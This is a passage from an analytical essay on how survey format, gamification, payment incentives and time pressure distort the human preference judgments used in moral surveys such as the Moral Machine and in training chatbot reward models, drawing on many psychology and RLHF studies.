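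"Equal" is also vague, because it doesn't specify what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. A car that always stays on course is impartial in this sense, but it doesn't give a man and a woman equal chances if the woman is standing in its path. The researchers replaced the vague option with three specific rules and asked 102 people about each. Staying on course was chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for deciding at random and 61% for alternating between the two kinds of victim.

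| Wording of the third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, decide at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Participants preferred to ignore gender under every wording, but the forced choices gave them no way to say so. For age, however, 59% of participants preferred to save the child once the third option described what the car would actually do. The sample was small, but the result makes it hard to attribute the Moral Machine's preference for the young to forced choice alone.

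### Where the sliders started

Awad and colleagues also collected evidence with sliders. After finishing a session, visitors who agreed to help explain their decisions saw nine of them, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. The reply reports the final positions for 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

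These positions mostly agreed with the clicks. Users favoured people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and pedestrians who were crossing legally. They most often chose the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, where the clicks had shown weak preferences. The exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in their clicks but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that the clicks may have shown a bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

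The site set each slider's starting position using a rough estimate of the user's preference based on their clicks, so a user who left a slider alone would appear to confirm those clicks. The researchers repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it (190,862 to 581,496 people, depending on the slider) and found a similar pattern.

A slider's starting position still influences the answer. People who adjust a number they have been given often stop too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A user whose age slider started near the baby might have wanted equal treatment but dragged it only part of the way to the middle. If someone's clicks had been evenly balanced between men and women, the gender slider would have started near the midpoint, so leaving it near there is weak evidence that they were committed to equality.

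The agreement on age is therefore less convincing than one would expect from half a million users. The result for status is stronger, because users' final answers differed from what their clicks implied despite any pull from the sliders' starting positions. Random starting positions would have shown how strong that pull was.

### Prices, comparisons, order and missing options

Asking people to price options instead of choosing between them can change which option they favor. The reversals that Slovic reviewed go back to an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Students chose between pairs like this and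 later put a price on each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. A likely reason is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

Preferences can also reverse when people judge options one at a time instead of together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20. Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

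The problem in the dictionary example could also arise in chatbot training, where annotators usually see two answers and users see one. Someone reading only one answer might not notice a difference in detail that decided the comparison, and might be more bothered by an abrupt tone. The Moral Machine offers a partial test, because phone users could see only one outcome at a time and had to switch between them. Awad and colleagues found somewhat different effects on phones and computers, but always in the same direction. Phone users could still compare the outcomes before choosing, so they were not making separate judgments in Hsee's sense.

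The position of an option can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this kind of variation from changes in how someone weighs legitimate considerations, since a reward model should not learn from the order in which options are presented.

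The usual remedy is to randomise the order, as the Moral Machine did. Awad and colleagues found similar effects whether they looked at outcomes on the left or on the right. Comparing the sides can't detect a general habit of clicking one side, because that habit would raise the figures for young and old characters on that side equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Randomising still prevents the habit from favouring either age group, although the habit adds noise. As another precaution, the driving survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) avoided labels such as "first" and "second" or "left" and "right", and asked participants how confident they were in each choice.

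A missing "don't know" option can lead people to report opinions they don't have. Schuman and Presser (1980), in *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance*, asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone could have heard of. About three in ten gave an opinion when the question offered only support or opposition, compared with about one in ten when it also offered a "no opinion" option. A forced choice between two chatbot answers creates the same risk, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes the resulting click from a real preference.

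### Rating answers and ranking them

Chatbot developers can ask annotators to score each answer separately or to compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 for the ratings, and for the rankings they chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that scores of 5 and 4 counted as a preference for the first answer. The converted ratings differed from the direct rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons judged by people.

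The disagreement rate is close to the 67% that random answers would produce if all three verdicts were equally likely, but a disagreement need not be a reversal. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7. Someone who gives two excellent answers a 7 and then prefers one in a direct comparison has not contradicted themselves, but the pair counts as a disagreement.

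Some of the 58% probably also reflects ordinary differences of opinion. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority verdict of three others and found agreement of only 62.7%, even after giving half credit when just one side called the answers equal. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to measure, with the same strict scoring, how often judgments differ when people use the same format twice.

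There was some evidence of a systematic difference, however. Annotators sometimes rated the denser answer in a pair higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing the two directly. This resembles Hsee's result, since a mistake may be easier to notice when the other answer contradicts it. Ratings and direct comparisons also conflicted more often when people saw the two answers as close in quality.

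The evaluation format affected which training method seemed to work better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because the human dataset was too small. Each reward model then picked the best of several answers from the chatbot. When people ranked the results against a reference answer, the ranking-trained system improved on the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people used ratings instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tested only with rankings could conclude that training on rankings worked twice as well, but the test with ratings shows no such advantage.

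Scoring formats also matter for the AI systems that supply some of today's judgments. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) found that changing the scoring protocol shifted AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts varied so much between raters that their ranking under one protocol might not hold under the other. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it means that replacing human annotators with AI doesn't remove the problem.

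### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices match the formula an algorithm assumes, rather than improve the formula as researchers usually do. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then compared short clips of a vehicle moving across a grid. The vehicle might lose a point for each move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination.

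The researchers tested two main assumptions about how people compare clips. Under the partial return model, people prefer the clip that earns more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far the vehicle strays from the best possible play. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may score well despite making poor decisions. The paper gives the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision.

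Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people's choices in three ways:

- **Showing the calculation.** Displaying each clip's points or regret moved choices towards the displayed measure, even though nobody told participants to use it. Each condition had about 40 people.
- **Teaching the calculation.** Participants who learned to calculate one of the measures also followed it more closely, with 10 people in each condition. When they then judged clips from a different game, the training still worked for points but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.
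- **Changing the question.** Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift. These conditions had nine people each.

Wording could also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider both the points earned and the vehicle's prospects at the end of the clip. Instead, the question shifted people's answers significantly towards the regret model.

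There is a good case that these methods improve measurement. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, because a path can be better in its result or in the decisions made along it. If the algorithm assumes one meaning and the annotator has the other in mind, the algorithm will misinterpret an honest answer. The game's scoring rules are known, so the researchers could check what the algorithm learned. In most of the experiments, when people were steered towards one of these meanings, the rewards the algorithm learned produced near-optimal driving more often.

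In one experiment, people who had learned to calculate points followed the partial return model much more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices produced worse driving. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what choices based only on points can reveal about the underlying rewards. They could detect the problem because they knew the true scoring rules, whereas a chatbot developer has no such rules to check against and might see only that annotators had become more predictable. The experiments also excluded "can't tell" answers, so the results don't show how the methods affect people who have no preference.

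Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is plausible in a game where everyone has just learned the same scoring rules, but less so for questions of value, where people may construct their preferences as they answer. A new question or a training session could then change the preference itself.

Whether this is a problem depends on whose judgment the annotators are supposed to provide. If they are applying the designers' standards, training them is like giving exam markers a scoring guide, and greater agreement is the purpose. If they represent the public, teaching them the designers' rule produces artificial agreement, because their answers then reflect that rule.

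Clarifying a question is easier to defend than teaching people how to answer it. Developers could ask an annotator judging advice for the nervous speaker which answer would help more by the end of the next day. That specifies what to judge but leaves the choice to the annotator. Developers can also give different wordings to random groups of annotators and compare the results, as the studies of self-driving cars did for gender and age.

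## What game features and payment per answer do

Gamification means adding game features to an activity that isn't a game. These features include points, progress bars, characters, playful graphics and results to share with friends. Survey designers hope gamification will keep people interested. It could change who takes part, how much effort they make and what they answer, and an improvement in one doesn't imply an improvement in the others. For example, a playful quiz about self-driving cars might attract students who would ignore an email from a polling company. They might read every question closely but choose the answers that will look good when they share their results.

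### Gamified and plain surveys

In *Gamification of Online Surveys*, Harms, Biegler and colleagues turned a questionnaire about sport into a video game. Players answered yes-or-no questions by kicking a ball into one side of a goal, and showed how much they agreed with a statement by how far they threw a javelin. They earned coins to spend on hats and sunglasses for their character. The researchers assigned 60 people alternately to the game and the ordinary questionnaire.

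Players who finished the game rated it 3.29 for fun on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.32 for the plain survey. Only 21 of 30 people finished the game, while 26 of 30 finished the plain survey, but that gap could easily arise by chance. The game took about 19 minutes instead of 9, although some of that time must have been spent kicking and throwing. The length of written answers is a better sign of effort than time, and it did not differ significantly (about 18 words in the game and 15 in the plain survey).

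Answers differed significantly on 4 of 61 questions, when chance alone would produce about three. Harms and colleagues concluded that the game barely influenced the answers. But all four differences involved negatively worded statements that players answered with the javelin, and players agreed less each time, so the javelin may have made strong agreement harder to express. Also, with only 47 completed surveys, the study would probably have missed a moderate shift on any single question.

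In *All fun and games?*, Downes-Le Guin, Mechling and Ruyle (2011) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a questionnaire: plain text, decorative pictures, pictures that were part of the questions, or a game. In the game, respondents crossed a fantasy world and collected swords and shields while answering questions about energy (Research Live, *The rules of the game*). *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) reports that 72% of people assigned to the game completed it, compared with 93% for the other versions.

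A game built around the survey's subject might work better than one that adds swords to questions about energy policy. NeoAcademic's *Gamifying Surveys to Increase Completion Rate and Data Quality* (2014) argued that mini-games and fancy graphics were unlikely to do much, and that building a story into the questions was more promising. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested a game of this kind with 769 Swiss adults. Players ran for mayor of a town worried about its wastewater. They met animal characters who each championed one objective, and then decided how much weight to give each of ten objectives. A comparison group got the same information without the story. Half of each group also answered the weighting questions in a second way and had a chance to resolve any inconsistencies.

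Players learned slightly more about the objectives, gaining about half a point more on a ten-point test. They were also tested on picking out correct statements about their own priorities, but there the game made no statistically significant improvement. Nor did it make a clear difference to how often people gave suspicious answers, such as weighting every objective equally. The study was designed to measure learning, so these results don't show whether the game changed which objectives people put first.

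In the companion study of 785 people by Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, more respondents dropped out of the game than out of the plain survey. Without the consistency check, the dropout rate was 66.7% for the game and 52.9% for the survey. With the check, the rates were 79.2% and 64.3%. A server crash during the game caused some of the losses, but some people left because they found choosing an avatar "unsafe and not serious". Among those who finished, the researchers excluded about 12% of players and 10% of plain-survey respondents for rushing or for giving the same answer repeatedly. That difference could be chance, and it doesn't suggest that the game made people more careful.

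The Swiss comparisons have two further weaknesses. The researchers ran the plain versions in spring 2021 and the games that autumn, so events in between could have affected the results. Most people also left before the end, so those who remained in each group may differ in more than age, gender and education, the characteristics the researchers compared.

Most of these studies measured enjoyment, learning or completion, but not validity, meaning whether the answers reflected what people value. *Gamified Environmental Multi‐Criteria Decision Analysis* (Aubert, Lienert and Helversen, 2022) is an exception. It tested for a known error in how people weigh objectives. Cost should have little weight in choosing a wastewater plan if the most expensive one costs a household only 10 francs a year more than the cheapest, and far more weight if the difference is 1,000 francs, but people usually adjust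 their weights too little. The researchers designed a game that drew attention to these differences. People found it more entertaining than the plain version, but it didn't correct the error.

Reviews of crowdsourcing, in which an organisation divides work among many people online, are more favourable. Morschheuser, Hamari and colleagues (2017), in *Gamified crowdsourcing*, concluded that gamification had increased both participation and the quality of the work. Quality is easier to judge when a task has a right answer, such as classifying pictures of galaxies, than when people are asked what they value. Gamification can also make data worse. *Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* (2013) compared three gamified versions of a market research survey with a standard one, using over 600 participants, and found that some game elements compromised people's answers. It proposed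 designs to correct these problems while keeping the survey motivating.

### Scoring points by matching a partner

Some games go further and award points for particular answers. The best-known example is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers see the same picture and type words until they have both typed the same one, which becomes a label for the picture. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. They score points for each match and a large bonus for matching on 15 pictures in two and a half minutes.

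Players are told to "think like each other" and are never asked to describe the picture. But the picture is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and "purse", they match on "purse", which is a good label. The game was also popular. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels, and 33 of them played more than 1,000 games each.

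Because players score by matching, they do best with words that a stranger is likely to type. Someone who recognises a rare breed of dog will score faster with "dog" than with the name of the breed. Von Ahn and Dabbish found that the first labels were often very general, such as "man", so they banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on. This made players find other labels, but those could be predictable too. For *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic wrote a program that guessed labels without using the picture, relying only on the banned words, if there were any. It matched its human partner on 69% of pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one banned word.

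For labelling objects, this is a limited problem, since "dog" is true even if it isn't very informative. For questions of value, rewarding the expected answer can hide what people think. Take the hypothetical college-admissions chatbot, with 80% of users against mentioning the Pell Grant and 20% in favour. Suppose a game shows two users an answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, and gives them 10 points if they choose the same one:

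1. If everyone chooses honestly, 80% choose the answer without the grant.
2. A user who wants the grant mentioned and says so has a 20% chance of matching, worth 2 points on average. Choosing the other answer is worth 8.
3. If half of these users switch to earn more points, the vote becomes 90% to 10%, and the Bradley–Terry score gap grows from about 1.4 to 2.2.
4. The remaining users now have only a 10% chance of matching if they answer honestly, so they have even more reason to switch. If they all do, the vote is unanimous.

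A developer looking at the honest votes could see that a fifth of users disagreed and ask why, but can't see this from the unanimous votes. Votes can become unanimous even without a real majority, because if everyone believes that most people favour an answer, everyone earns more by choosing it. But the distortion depends on what players believe about each other, and someone who wrongly assumes that most people share their view will still give it.

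Banning the most popular answer wouldn't solve this. Players would switch to the next most predictable answer, and the results would list views that players expect others to hold, without showing how many people hold them.

*Matchin* (2009) shows two players a pair of pictures and asks each to click the one they think their partner would prefer. The game attracted tens of thousands of players and collected millions of judgments. These predictions of other people's preferences suit a website that wants to put widely liked pictures first. In *Learning Consensus Opinion*, Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin likewise used a game to collect preferences between image-search results because they wanted a consensus ranking. The same method would be a poor way to learn where people disagree.

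### One crash or a rule for every car

The Moral Machine gives no points for matching, so visitors have no such reason to hide an unusual view. Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* that the Moral Machine's question is the wrong one, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Each dilemma is about a single crash, but a car company has to choose one rule for all crashes.

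Someone judging a single crash might want the car to hit an elderly person rather than a baby in a pushchair. Jaques asks readers to imagine cars following that rule in a supermarket car park. Children could run about safely while cars swerved away from them and into elderly shoppers, who would soon be unable to go there. Other rules have side effects too. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, it would be safer to walk in the road. If cars spared only people crossing legally, people would be killed for jaywalking. Thinking about rules can also lead people to reject the choice and ask for guardrails or better-placed crossings instead, but visitors to the Moral Machine cannot do that.

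The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car couldn't avoid hitting someone, which should be rare. But the rule would always place the remaining risk, however small, on the same people, and a single dilemma doesn't show this.

Asking about rules may not be enough to change people's answers. In Bigman and Gray's forced choices about how to program cars, most people still favoured women, and in Paulo and colleagues' study most still favoured children. Neither study had participants work through what such a rule would do to a car park or a street, so the studies don't show whether that would change people's minds.

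One reply to Jaques is that a playful website reached millions of people around the world, many of whom would never have answered an ordinary survey about traffic policy. That reach is valuable for comparing countries, but more answers about single crashes only estimate more precisely what people choose in single crashes. Jaques accepts that the format is appealing, and ends by asking whether someone could make an equally enjoyable game about the effects of different rules.

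### Payment per answer

Payment per item gives annotators a similar reason to answer quickly. Suppose a company pays 20 cents for each comparison of two chatbot answers. One annotator reads carefully and takes two minutes, while another skims and takes 40 seconds. The company then adds a 10-cent bonus for each answer that matches the majority of other annotators, which the careful annotator earns 80% of the time and the skimmer earns 65% of the time.

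| | Comparisons per hour | Matches per hour | Hourly pay without bonus | Hourly pay with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 30 | 24 | $6.00 | $8.40 |
| Skimmer | 90 | 58.5 | $18.00 | $23.85 |

The bonus is meant to reward accuracy, but it widens the pay gap because the skimmer gets more matches per hour despite being wrong more often. A larger bonus would widen the gap further. A fine for each mismatch would work better, but in this example careful reading would pay more only if the fine exceeded 47 cents, more than twice the payment for a comparison.

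These figures are invented and assume that annotators care only about money, but many people also want to do a job well. None of the survey experiments above varied pay, so they can't show how strongly annotators respond to it. Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed but doesn't guarantee attention. In the sports survey, people spent twice as long on the game without writing significantly more.

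An agreement bonus also affects careful annotators, for the same reason as in the matching games. Suppose an annotator thinks the brisk answer to the nervous speaker is better but expects 73% of annotators to choose the sympathetic one. With a 10-cent bonus, choosing the brisk answer earns 2.7 cents on average, while choosing the sympathetic one earns 7.3. If annotators are meant to represent the public, the bonus pays them to hide their disagreement.

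Someone can disagree with the majority and still be making an effort. Pinitas (2026), in *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, analysed data from people who turned a mouse wheel to record changes in what they saw or heard. Among 20 people tracking colour or pitch, those who recorded more changes agreed with the majority more often, but among five researchers tracking how engaging video-game clips were, those who recorded more changes agreed less often. Pinitas suggests that active annotators who disagree about an abstract quality may be reporting an informed personal view. If so, a bonus for agreement on such qualities would favour people who recorded fewer changes.

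This evidence is weak, partly because the second group had only five annotators. The result could also be an artefact of the method. If the majority recorded no change at most moments in the clips, anyone who recorded more changes would disagree with them more often, even if the quality being judged wasn't abstract. Pinitas argues that the opposite result for colour and pitch rules this out, since the processing was identical. But those stimuli may have changed more often, so inactive annotators missed changes that the majority saw.

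### Separating the game from the question

No study has isolated the effect of game features on moral answers. The Moral Machine had no version without game features for comparison, and the later surveys about self-driving cars differed from it in their participants, wording and options as well as their format. The controlled comparisons of gamified surveys covered topics such as sport, energy and wastewater.

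Gundry and Deterding (2019), in *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games*, found few systematic studies of how games affect research data in general. They explain that the effects are hard to isolate because changing one feature of a game can change how people play the rest of it, and the same change can matter in one game but not in another. A time limit, for instance, makes chess a very different game but barely affects the fast-moving shooting game Quake. Players may also behave strategically to win, or take a choice less seriously because they are playing.

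To test the effect of game features directly, researchers could recruit people before telling them which format they would get, then randomly assign each person to a format. Every group would see the same dilemmas, with the same options and wording. One group would get plain descriptions, and each of the others would get one added feature, such as cartoon graphics or results to share. The researchers would need to track who left early, to distinguish a change in people's answers from a change in who finished. If the answers differed between groups, the researchers could then give everyone time and reasons to reconsider the dilemmas, and see which format had produced answers closer to people's considered judgments.

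## What time pressure does to a judgment

Annotators who earn a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to hurry, and few visitors to a playful website will think about a dilemma for long. Haste could make people less reliable, so that they more often click the option they like less, or it could change which option most of them prefer. A standard model of decision-making helps show when to expect each effect.

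### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running tally of noisy evidence. Suppose an annotator is comparing answers A and B. The tally starts at zero, rises when the annotator notices something in favour of A, and falls when they notice something in favour of B. They click A if the tally reaches +b and B if it reaches −b.

The tally moves by an average of v per second. This drift represents how much better the annotator finds A. Random noise, with a variance of 1 per second, also moves the tally up and down, which is why someone can answer the same question differently on another day. The threshold b represents how much evidence the annotator wants before clicking.

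Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe this as the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. Researchers have applied it to choices between foods and between payments at different dates. The probability of clicking A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. The gap therefore depends on both how much the annotator prefers A and how much evidence they wait for, and we can't separate the two from clicks alone.

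The average time before a click is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. For example, if v and b are both 1, the annotator clicks A 88% of the time, with the tally at +1, and B 12% of the time, with the tally at −1. The average tally at the click is therefore 0.76. Since the tally rises by 1 per second on average, the average time before a click is 0.76 seconds.

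Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, which means a lower threshold. Here is what happens if the annotator halves it:

| Threshold (b) | Chance of clicking A | Score gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 0.76 seconds |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 | 0.23 seconds |

These numbers are only an illustration, and a real comparison of two chatbot answers takes far longer. Hurrying cuts the annotator's time by about 70% and halves the apparent gap between the answers. The annotator still favours A, but by a smaller majority. A majority vote of five hurried annotators would favour A about 88% of the time, as often as one patient annotator would. With 25 hurried annotators, that rises to more than 99%.

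As with random answers, extra annotators don't restore the gap, which settles at 1 instead of 2. If people hurried equally over every comparison, all the gaps would halve and the ranking would stay the same. But people may hurry more over some material. Suppose annotators have a drift of 1 towards the better of two long medical answers but rush, with a threshold of 0.5. They have a weaker drift of 0.6 towards the better of two short jokes but take their time, with a threshold of 1. The gap is 1 for the medical answers and 1.2 for the jokes, so the reward model learns that the choice of joke matters more.

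The model also predicts that haste does the least damage to strong preferences. With a drift of 3, halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of clicking A only from 99.8% to 95%. Close choices are slower and less reliable, which fits the slower, unstable answers in the kidney studies.

### When a longer look reverses the choice

All of this assumes the drift stays constant, which is doubtful when people are reading. Someone can see at a glance that an answer is fluent and well laid out, but they have to reach a false claim and think about it to notice that it's false.

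Suppose A is polished but contains a factual error, and B is plain but correct. For the first half second, the annotator notices only the polish, and the drift is +1. Then they notice the error, and the drift becomes −2. This example has a deadline instead of a threshold. When the deadline arrives, the annotator must click, and they choose A if the tally is above zero. These numbers are also invented for illustration.

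At half a second, the tally averages 0.5. Its standard deviation is the square root of the time elapsed, which is about 0.71, so the tally is above zero 76% of the time. At two seconds, the annotator has had a second and a half to take in the error, and the average has fallen to 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −2.5. The standard deviation is about 1.41, so the tally is above zero about 4% of the time.

| Deadline | Average tally | Choose the polished answer | Score gap in favour of polish |
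|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | 76% | 1.2 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 second | −0.5 | 31% | −0.8 |
| 2 seconds | −2.5 | 4% | −3.2 |

Adding annotators can't correct this. With 25 annotators and a half-second deadline, the majority would choose the polished answer more than 99% of the time. The even split at 0.75 seconds is also misleading because it suggests indifference, when almost everyone would prefer B after another second or so.

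A deadline isn't necessary for this to happen. An annotator with a low threshold will often have clicked A before reaching the error.

The half-second judgment could better predict which answer a user will like while skimming on a phone, though, because the user may not notice the error either.

### Moral dilemmas under time pressure

Most experiments on haste and moral judgment test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, people often have a fast emotional reaction against a harmful act, and need slower, effortful reasoning to conclude that the lives it saves justify it. The standard example is the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large stranger into its path. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice the utilitarian answer and rejecting it the deontological answer. The theory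 predicts that people with less time to think will give fewer utilitarian answers, at least in dilemmas that provoke a strong emotional reaction.

Suter and Hertwig (2011) tested how time pressure affects moral judgments in *Time and moral judgment*, with 67 psychology students in Basel. The students had up to 35 seconds to read each of ten dilemmas. A question then appeared on a new screen, asking whether the proposed action was morally right. One group had to answer within 8 seconds, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering.

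In three dilemmas, someone had to use physical force on a victim as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a person out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried students rejected the sacrifice 52% of the time, and the other students 31% of the time. In the remaining dilemmas, where the harm was a side effect or less personal, time made no significant difference. A second experiment with 80 students replaced the time limits with instructions to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate. The results were similar, with 50% rejecting the sacrifice in the fast group and 32% in the slow group.

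These results fit Greene's prediction, but 52% and 50% are also close to what guessing would produce. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, suggest that an even split on moral dilemmas in general might come from people answering at random rather than reasoning in either of the ways the theory describes. Guessing can't have been widespread in Suter and Hertwig's study, though. In the personal dilemmas where the harm was a side effect, hurried students rejected the sacrifice only 21% of the time, which is further from an even split than the 26% for students who waited. Hurried students could still have guessed on the three hardest dilemmas.

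Another of Suter and Hertwig's results suggests that the passing of time, rather than the opportunity to reason, may have been responsible. They distracted another 34 students for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive judgment. These students rejected the sacrifice 31% of the time, the same as those who had spent three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students had processed the dilemma unconsciously. An initial shock might also have faded during the delay.

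A much larger experiment found no overall effect. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to respond within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 35 seconds. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. But the averages hide some larger differences:

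| Dilemma | Accepted the sacrifice within 35 seconds | Accepted it after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a trolley from five people to one | 66% | 59% |
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to save five | 25% | 15% |
| Divert deadly fumes from three patients to one | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

The increases for the switch and footbridge dilemmas were statistically significant and contradict Greene's prediction. The fall for the lifeboat dilemma fits his prediction, and was significant once Tinghög and colleagues controlled for age, gender and country.

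Guessing alone can't explain this pattern. If 29% of the hurried group had answered at random, acceptance in the footbridge dilemma would have risen from 15% to 25%, as it did. But acceptance in the switch dilemma would have fallen from 59% to about 56%, whereas it rose to 66%. A lower threshold has the same problem, because in the simple drift-diffusion model it should also move every majority towards an even split. Haste seems to have changed which considerations people weighed, in a different way for each dilemma.

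To check whether their time limits made people think less, Tinghög and colleagues ran a separate session with a question that has a right answer. Participants imagined winning money by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The large bowl had 100 beans, nine of them coloured, and the small bowl had 10 beans, one of them coloured. The small bowl gives better odds, 10% against 9%, but the large one has more coloured beans. When people had to answer within 7 seconds, 33.8% chose the large bowl. When they had to wait 20 seconds, 18.3% did. As with the polished answer that contains a factual error, a striking feature points to one option and a less obvious feature points to the other, and people in a hurry are more likely to follow the striking one.

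Researchers have also tried to limit reasoning by giving people a second task, called a cognitive load. In an experiment by Greene's group, 82 students judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but not other answers, as the theory predicts. However, it didn't make utilitarian answers rarer. Tinghög and colleagues ran a load experiment with 311 Swedish students, some of whom had to remember seven-digit numbers. Students under load gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the rest. This difference could again be due to chance.

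Quinlan and Cohen report a cognitive load experiment in which remembering a pattern of dots made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but no less willing to kill one to save 500. The case for saving 500 may be so obvious that people need little thought to accept it, just as a strong drift can lead to the same choice even when the threshold is low. Critics conclude instead that haste made people more responsive to the numbers, because the number of people saved made no difference to the answers when there was no extra task or time pressure.

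### Response times and second answers

Another way to test the theory is to let people answer at their own pace and measure how long they take. If rejecting the sacrifice is an emotional reflex and accepting it requires reasoning, accepting it should take longer. It did in Greene's early work, for dilemmas like the footbridge. But according to Quinlan and Cohen, a later reanalysis found that the pattern depended on a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people had accepted the sacrifice, and disappeared without them.

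People tend to give rare answers slowly, whatever the content of those answers. Baron and colleagues, whose work Tinghög and colleagues review, found no difference in speed between the two answers to a dilemma when people were equally likely to give either. Baron and Gürçay then combined 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which judgment someone would make.

The drift-diffusion model can produce slow utilitarian answers without a separate reasoning process. Suppose half of the people facing the footbridge dilemma are firmly against pushing, with a drift of 2 towards refusing, and the other half are torn, with a drift of zero. Everyone has a threshold of 1. The firm half almost always refuse, and take 0.48 seconds on average. The torn half accept half the time, and take one second on average. Nearly everyone who accepts is therefore torn, so accepting takes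 0.98 seconds on average and refusing takes 0.66. Accepting is slower because the people who accept find the choice difficult, but a researcher might conclude that accepting requires more reasoning.

Studies that ask for two answers avoid this problem by following each person's judgment over time. Bago and De Neys asked participants to respond with the first thing that came to mind, and then to think carefully and respond again. By Quinlan and Cohen's account, the results were roughly as follows:

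| First answer | Second answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the sacrifice | Accept | 74% |
| Reject it | Accept | 11% |
| Reject it | Reject | 10% |
| Accept it | Reject | 5% |

Only 11 of the 85 people who ended up accepting the sacrifice (about 13%) had first rejected it. If utilitarian answers required people to overcome an initial reaction, most of the 85 should have done so. Extra time changed about one answer in six.

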